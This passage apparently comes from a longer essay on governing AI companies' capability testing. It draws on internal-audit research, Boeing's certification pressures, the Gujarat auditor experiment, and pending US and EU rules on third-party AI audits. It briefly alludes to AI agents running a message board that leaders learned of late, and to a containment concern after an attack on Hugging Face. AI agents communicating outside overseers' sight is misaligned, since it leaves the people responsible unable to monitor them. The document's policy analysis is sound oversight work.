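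A broader survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries produced a lower figure. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that 23% had been ordered to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid. Another 11% preferred not to answer, and Rittenberg, who wrote the report, added them to get a "pressure score" of 34%. If those who declined to answer had received such orders at the same rate as those who answered, the figure would be about 26% (23 out of 89). Heads of audit probably report more pressure because executives take complaints to the person in charge. Neither result shows how many auditors gave in.

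### Where capability testers fit in the three lines

Many companies divide responsibility for risk according to the IIA's *Three Lines Model*. People in the first line make and sell the product and manage its risks. Specialists in the second line, such as compliance or security staff, advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

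At an AI company, the researchers who train a model and the managers who release it are in the first line. Capability testers belong mostly in the second line, because they supply expertise and can challenge a release. An internal auditor would check whether the testers ran the tests the company had promised, whether they had enough time, and whether the published account matched their notes.

Chartered IIA's *New lines* explains that the lines describe roles and that one team may have several. OpenAI's head of Preparedness, for example, does second-line work when measuring a danger and something closer to first-line work when building protection against it. Anthropic's red team combined testing with public advocacy, which is not a risk-management role.

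Under the model, moving testers between the policy and technical divisions changes which executive they answer to, but they remain in the second line, under management. Only the third line reports functionally to the board.

### Which auditors outsiders trust

James (2003), in *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*, surveyed lending officers, who use companies' accounts to decide whether to lend. The officers thought an in-house audit department was less able to prevent fraudulent accounts if it reported to senior management than if it reported only to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

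The officers had about as much confidence in work done by an outside firm as in the same work done by employees, provided both reported to the audit committee. They may have thought the outsiders had more expertise, but they believed employees knew the company better.

*The effects of internal audit role and reporting relationships on investor perceptions* describes an experiment with a similar result. The experiment used 84 MBA students as stand-ins for ordinary investors and randomly varied what they read about a company's head of audit. In one version, he reported to the audit committee on strategy and to the chief executive on administration. In the other, he reported to the chief financial officer on both. The students found the company's disclosures significantly more credible in the first version, apparently because they thought the auditors had provided more assurance about the figures.

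Both studies measured opinions about an organization chart, and neither measured whether auditors caught fraud. They suggest that an AI company could gain credibility by giving its testers a reporting line to the board, even if the tests stayed the same. That is a reason to make the change, but also a reason for outsiders not to be too impressed by it.

### What the reporting line does to the findings

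*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The researchers varied how much fraud risk a case presented and whether the auditor would report to the audit committee or to management.

In the experiment, auditors who reported to the audit committee felt more personally threatened than those who reported to management, and they rated the risk of fraud lower. If reporting to the committee protected auditors, they should have felt freer to report a high risk. Breaking the judgment about fraud into parts did not bring the expected benefits either.

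One likely reason is that an auditor can raise a suspicion with a manager privately, while raising it with the board amounts to accusing people he works with every day. Norman and colleagues also concluded that the committee itself can threaten auditors' independence. The ratings came from an exercise, and an auditor with real evidence of fraud might be braver. Lower ratings are also not necessarily less accurate. Still, the reporting line is supposed to make auditors bolder, and in this experiment it had the opposite effect.

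A capability tester could react in the same way. If he speaks to the directors only when he wants to stop a launch, he will hesitate to speak to them at all. Regular private meetings would make these conversations more routine, and the IIA considers quarterly ones good practice.

In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) combined the IIA's survey data on 617 companies with government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits from 2000 through 2009. He defined misconduct as a credible allegation that executives had intentionally broken the law, for example through fraud or bribery. His measure of audit quality included the auditors' experience, certification and training, the size of the department, and its relationship with the audit committee.

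Misconduct occurred in 9.9% of the cases in the sample, each covering one company in one year. A company whose audit quality was one standard deviation above average was about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct. In the full dissertation, Ege gives a reduction of 0.5 points from a base of 1.6%, apparently because he calculated it for a company that was average in every other respect. The proportional reductions are similar, at roughly a quarter and 30% respectively.

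He then looked separately at the auditors' competence and their objectivity, which is more closely related to whom they report to. Companies with more competent auditors tended to have less misconduct, but companies with more objective auditors did not. After their misconduct came to light, companies tended to hire more experienced and better certified auditors, but their auditors' objectivity changed no more than at similar companies.

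The study was observational, so honest executives may have been more willing to hire good auditors. The data also include only misconduct that someone discovered. A formal reporting line may also be a poor measure of independence. Ege cites an audit committee member at another company who said that the head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair but actually reported to the chief executive. If many companies worked like that, a study of formal reporting lines would find little effect even if real independence mattered a lot.

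The evidence that reporting to the board makes auditors look trustworthy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes what they find. Ege's result also suggests that an AI company that fixes its reporting lines still needs to hire people who know how to test a model.

### Boeing's certifiers

Most internal auditors examine procedures and accounts. Some Boeing employees do work closer to capability testing, because they judge whether an aircraft is safe enough to sell. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, does not have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorizes a unit of employees on Boeing's payroll to do some of the checking on its behalf.

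The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and its own managers supervised them. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House committee investigating the aircraft's certification obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the certifiers who responded said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

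In a later case directly about placement, the FAA proposed in 2020 to fine Boeing $1.25 million, alleging that certifiers at its South Carolina factory reported to managers outside the approved structure and that managers had pressured or interfered with them. That year Congress made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with certifiers' work. The same law gave the FAA back a say in who could join the unit and ordered an expert review.

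Boeing meanwhile reorganized the unit's management. The expert panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of documents to examine the new arrangement and the company's wider safety culture. In February 2024, the panel reported that the reorganization had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not eliminated them. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the health of the safety culture differently.

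The FAA soon alleged the kind of case the panel had worried about. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a certifier to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the certifier had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Later that month, the FAA still let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The agency had withdrawn that authority in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

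The reorganization seems to have helped, but it could not stop a colleague with a deadline from pressuring a certifier. The panel's report also does not show how often pressure changed a decision, since its evidence was mostly about what employees had experienced and feared. AI companies could learn the most from the detail about salaries and furloughs, because a tester who formally reports to the board may still worry about the manager who ranks him for layoffs.

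Unlike AI testers, Boeing's certifiers also have published federal standards to compare an aircraft with and a law that protects them from interference by their supervisors. An AI tester who thinks a model has crossed a loosely worded threshold may be able to cite only his employer's policy, which the employer can revise.

### Schuett's proposal for AI companies

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, proposed that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic adopt the IIA's arrangement. He argues that developers should copy established methods from other industries before inventing their own, and that internal audit is an "obvious first step".

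He expects three main benefits. Auditors could identify risk management that does not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the dangers, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The events of 2026 offer examples of what auditors might have examined. Without having to understand the agents' code, an auditor at OpenAI could have traced why the leaders responsible for incidents did not learn in time about the first sightings of the agents' message board. An auditor at Anthropic could have compared the August letter to Congress with what researchers knew on the day the company sent it.

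Routine audits could cover less dramatic decisions. Unlike outsiders who read system cards, an auditor could check whether the company set a threshold before it saw the score, and whether its stated reason for retiring a test matched the testers' internal messages.

Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that audits depend on the auditors' ability to recognize bad practices. Capture may be harder to avoid at an AI company than at a bank, because many AI companies are young, their founders are powerful, and an auditor who owns shares in the company could lose a lot of money by delaying a successful model.

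*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses whether to use employees, who can see secrets with less risk of leaks, or outside contractors, who are more independent. It also discusses how much technical information auditors need and how often they should audit. An annual audit would have limited use at a company that releases a new model every few weeks, but auditing every release would irritate everyone and might become a formality.

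Some researchers think no internal arrangement will be enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has worked out in other industries. They want independent outside auditors to examine a company's decisions and its internal use of models as well as the models it sells. The board would receive the full report, and the public a summary or redacted version. Internal audit reports normally stay inside the company, so this would partly fill that gap. It would also raise the question of who picks and pays the auditor.

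### Who had internal auditors in 2026

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft all have internal audit departments, as large listed companies usually do. Microsoft has connected its department to AI safety most explicitly, by making the framework it published in 2025 for its most advanced models subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. Google and Meta have not published audits of their capability tests, but this shows little, because companies rarely publish internal audits.

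The published safety procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic rely on executives and internal safety leaders instead. Either company may employ internal auditors for its finances, and Anthropic will need more of this auditing now that its shares trade publicly, because American law requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Those controls are meant to keep the accounts accurate, and assessing them doesn't show whether a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities was sound.

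The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI may push the companies further. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar independent body, that the company adequately assesses and reduces its most serious risks. A head of internal audit is one of the suggested choices, but a company may use an equivalent arrangement, so whether the auditors matter will depend on how loosely companies can interpret "equivalent".

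### Why auditors cannot do the testers' job

An internal auditor compares what a company does with a criterion, such as a law or the company's own policy. This works well if the policy requires ten days of elicitation and the testers spent two, but badly if the criterion is whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems, because someone has to decide what counts as many. When no suitable criteria exist, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) tells auditors to work them out with management or the board. At an AI company, this would mean asking the people under review to help set the criteria for that review.

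A fully documented test can still underestimate a model's abilities. METR once got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model on the same research tasks. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic's staff followed their procedure and recorded the result correctly, but someone would have had to test the model with a different method to find out that it could score much higher.

The company could hire auditors who can do this, or borrow engineers from other departments, as the IIA allows. They could repeat a sample of the tests and look for abilities the first team had missed. But if they took over the testing, they would be responsible for the work they were supposed to review, and the company would need other auditors to check it.

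## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires an outside auditor to check its internal testers still chooses the auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditors at randomly selected factories, then measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

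### How factories bought clean reports

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. The regulator could also cut off a polluting factory's electricity or water, and did so to roughly one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

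The factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although visiting a typical textile plant and analyzing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably never took the readings. A factory could replace a strict auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

Duflo and colleagues had engineers from independent colleges repeat the auditors' measurements to find out how much the auditors were misreporting. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors working under the usual system put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, while the engineers found only 19% there. The auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit, and the engineers found 59%. Factories aiming to pollute just under the limit can't explain the cluster in the auditors' readings, because the engineers' readings would then have clustered there too.

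### What happened when factories lost the choice

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, about half of them had to use a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
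- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced this to roughly 5%. Some auditors still cheated. They put 39% of factories just below the limit for smoke particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the factory had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

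The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' readings varied). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Honest audits seem to have changed the factories' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act. The worst polluters, for whom the regulator saved its harshest penalties, made the largest cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

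Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the overall effect can't be attributed to any single one. Accuracy pay has some separate evidence because it started a year after the rest. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when it began under the new system but didn't under the old one, though something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers thought the changes depended on each other, because without repeat checks a factory could have bribed its assigned auditor, and without random assignment auditors would still have wanted to be known as lenient.

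In this experiment, certification, rotation and the threat of losing a license did not keep auditors honest while the factories chose and paid them. The experiment studied outside auditors, so it is not direct evidence about moving a testing team from a policy division to a technical one.

The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. The engineers could measure the same chimney with the same instruments, whereas two teams acting in good faith can get very different scores from the same model, as METR and Anthropic did on the same research tasks. All the factories wanted low readings, but an AI company sometimes benefits from an alarming one. The cheating in Gujarat was visible as a pattern across hundreds of factories, but no AI company releases enough models for outsiders to spot a suspicious cluster of scores just below a threshold.

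### State laws and the European code

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires AI companies to hire an auditor. SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, release test summaries with each new model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. They may redact sensitive material if they explain why. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

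Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance with the law, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and must also assess the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to make staff follow the rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit the law's most significant departure from those of California and New York.

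According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, the Illinois law also bars the auditor and the company from having any financial interest in each other apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the result. This rules out the most direct way to buy a favorable result, but the company still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year, as factories in Gujarat could.

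The European Union's voluntary code of practice is more specific about what companies must test. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, but they choose the evaluators themselves. A company can skip this step if its model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies send the full report to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only if that would help to assess or reduce the risk.

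### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal bill with two levels of outside review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count a developer as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. The bill's rules on fees and financial interests are much like those in Illinois. The auditor would see unredacted records and interview staff, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report.

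A company with a weak framework could easily pass such an audit. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would therefore also need an independent verification organization. The Commerce Department would license this private body to judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough. The organization would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model without going to court first.

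The company would still choose and pay this verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, counts the competitive incentives of private specialists among the bill's advantages, but Gujarat's auditors competed by charging low fees and being lenient. A company would have even more reason to choose a lenient verifier if the verifier could trigger a suspension.

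The bill makes leniency riskier than it was in Gujarat. The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for a softer version first. A Commerce Department official could order another assessment to reproduce the findings. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. These provisions resemble Gujarat's repeat checks and accuracy pay, but the bill would not assign verifiers at random or pay them from a common fund. The official would also decide when to repeat an assessment, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that one reading in five would be checked. Another provision gives verifiers less reason to be careful, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct.

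The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. The House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues still listed the act as introduced (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

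If the bill passes, the Illinois audits may never begin. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of state law the bill is meant to override.

### What the rules would catch

The rules deal unevenly with the three points at which self-interest can bias a company's testing.

| Rule | Choosing the tests | Framing the results | Deciding what to publish |
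|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Company chooses and describes its method | California bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Summaries of assessments, with redactions |
| Illinois | Company chooses; auditor checks compliance | Auditor gives a second account | Summaries of assessments, with redactions |
| EU code | Four required dangers; outside evaluators in most cases | Regulator sees the full report | Public may see only a summary |
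| FRONTIER Act | Government sets minimum requirements; verifiers of the largest developers use their own methods | Ban on knowingly giving a false impression in release reports | Results of each assessment under the framework, with redactions |

Selective disclosure is the easiest of these to regulate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to report each catastrophic-risk assessment it conducted under its framework and the results. A reader who knew which tests the framework called for could see if one was missing. The company could still choose whether to disclose the results of tests it ran outside the framework.

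Framing is much harder to regulate. OpenAI could have reported either 63% or 90% for Astra on the same biology test without saying anything false. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false impressions covers only the report that accompanies a model, so it would not apply to a press release or congressional testimony. California's ban is broader but exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Anthropic could have used that defense for its August letter to Congress, since the sentence about misaligned goals was arguably true.

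None of these rules governs where a company puts its testers. All of them would allow a company to have its testers report to its chief lobbyist, though a few provisions come close to the subject:

- **California.** Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents must have an anonymous way to raise concerns inside a large developer. Those concerns must reach its officers and directors at least every quarter. A tester could use this to get around a policy chief, but the directors would not control his budget or his job, as they do for the head of audit under the internal auditors' standard.
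- **The EU code.** Its signs of a healthy risk culture include enough independence for the staff who assess risks to do so without bias. The code does not specify a reporting line.
- **The FRONTIER Act.** The annual audit would have to cover a company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for its framework. An auditor could object there to testers working under a lobbyist, and the company could publish the objection and change nothing.

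### Auditors' shares and second jobs

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. METR employees were among the contributors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard says that people who directly own shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in evaluations of that company. This is stricter than disclosure, which would tell readers about the conflict but let the same person do the work. The rule also covers individuals, while the bans in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act concern financial ties between the auditor and the developer. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to list individual staff members' conflicts of interest in their reports, but it would not automatically disqualify those staff.

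The word "directly" has mattered more since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, because evaluators may soon own a little of the company through a pension or an index fund. A ban on such holdings would disqualify almost everyone. The company's own testers, if they hold its shares, have the most to lose from a bad result, and none of these rules would require them to sell.

An evaluator can have ties to an AI company without owning its shares. Accenture evaluates Anthropic and also has a joint business group with it, and the FRONTIER Act does not define "financial interest" precisely enough to settle whether that would count. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling advice to the companies they examine. American law already bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to companies they audit.

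Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between jobs in auditing and the AI industry. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But they leave open who should pay, and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could gain work from compulsory audits, so the proposal deserves close examination, though these affiliations are hardly a reason to reject it.

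### Paying without choosing

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. The law would require companies to pay into a common fund. An independent administrator would select an evaluator for each job, considering expertise, experience and conflicts of interest, and pay it from the fund. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not name a replacement.

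Before testing began, the evaluator would record its question, its methods and the evidence it needed, and would have to justify any later changes. The fund would pay for each completed stage of work, with no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures. It would also hold a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by hiding evidence.

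The recorded plan would keep a company from quietly dropping a test after seeing the score. Separating payment from selection removes the reward for leniency that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But the experiment there tested a slightly different arrangement. Its central fund held money raised for the study, and the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators bid for work or take turns.

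Some of their precedents fit the proposal better than others. American companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. Drug regulation is closer to the proposal, since manufacturers pay fees toward the government's review of their products and cannot take an application to a more lenient regulator. Credit ratings show what can go wrong when the customer chooses the rater. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one rating agency could try another.

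Lawmakers have so far preferred voluntary schemes. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, sets up a state process for recognizing verification organizations but does not require any company to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verification organizations. Companies that pass can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, which gives them a reason both to take part and to look for the most lenient verifier.

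### Scarce experts, costs and secrets

Random assignment works only if there are enough auditors to assign. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organizations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators have social ties to the companies' staff, as some of METR's do. If only three organizations can do a job, and one has a conflict while another is busy, an administrator has to assign the third, just as the company would have had to hire it. Strict rules on evaluators' shareholdings and previous employers make the shortage worse, at least until more people train for the work.

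Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest companies. If an audit cost $20 million a year, an invented but generous figure, three years of audits would take 0.6% of the $10 billion in AI spending that makes a developer very large under the FRONTIER Act. For a developer that had just reached the lower tier, with $1 billion in spending, the same audits would take 6%. Delay may be a bigger burden than the fees, because engineers have to answer the auditors' questions and a release may have to wait. Fees can also be too low. The honest auditors in Gujarat needed nearly twice the usual fee, and a fund that paid AI evaluators too little would encourage them to skip the expensive parts, such as elicitation.

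Companies also have secrets to protect. The FRONTIER Act would let them confine auditors' work to company premises and restrict copying and even note-taking. Such restrictions are reasonable for model weights or for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. A common fund might increase companies' concern about secrecy by sending the same evaluator to several competitors. At present the companies largely settle these questions themselves, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access but kept the right to redact. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an outside arbitrator decide what evidence a company must hand over.

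Taking the choice away from companies also gives someone else power over the result. The FRONTIER Act would put licensing in the Commerce Department, whose secretary used a technical evaluation of DeepSeek to promote American AI. Officials who wanted to protect a national champion, or punish a company that had quarreled with the president, could license verifiers accordingly. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the body that approves evaluators from political changes. A lottery like Gujarat's would also help, because neither a company nor an official could pick the evaluator for a particular test. Someone would still have to decide which evaluators were qualified to enter the lottery.
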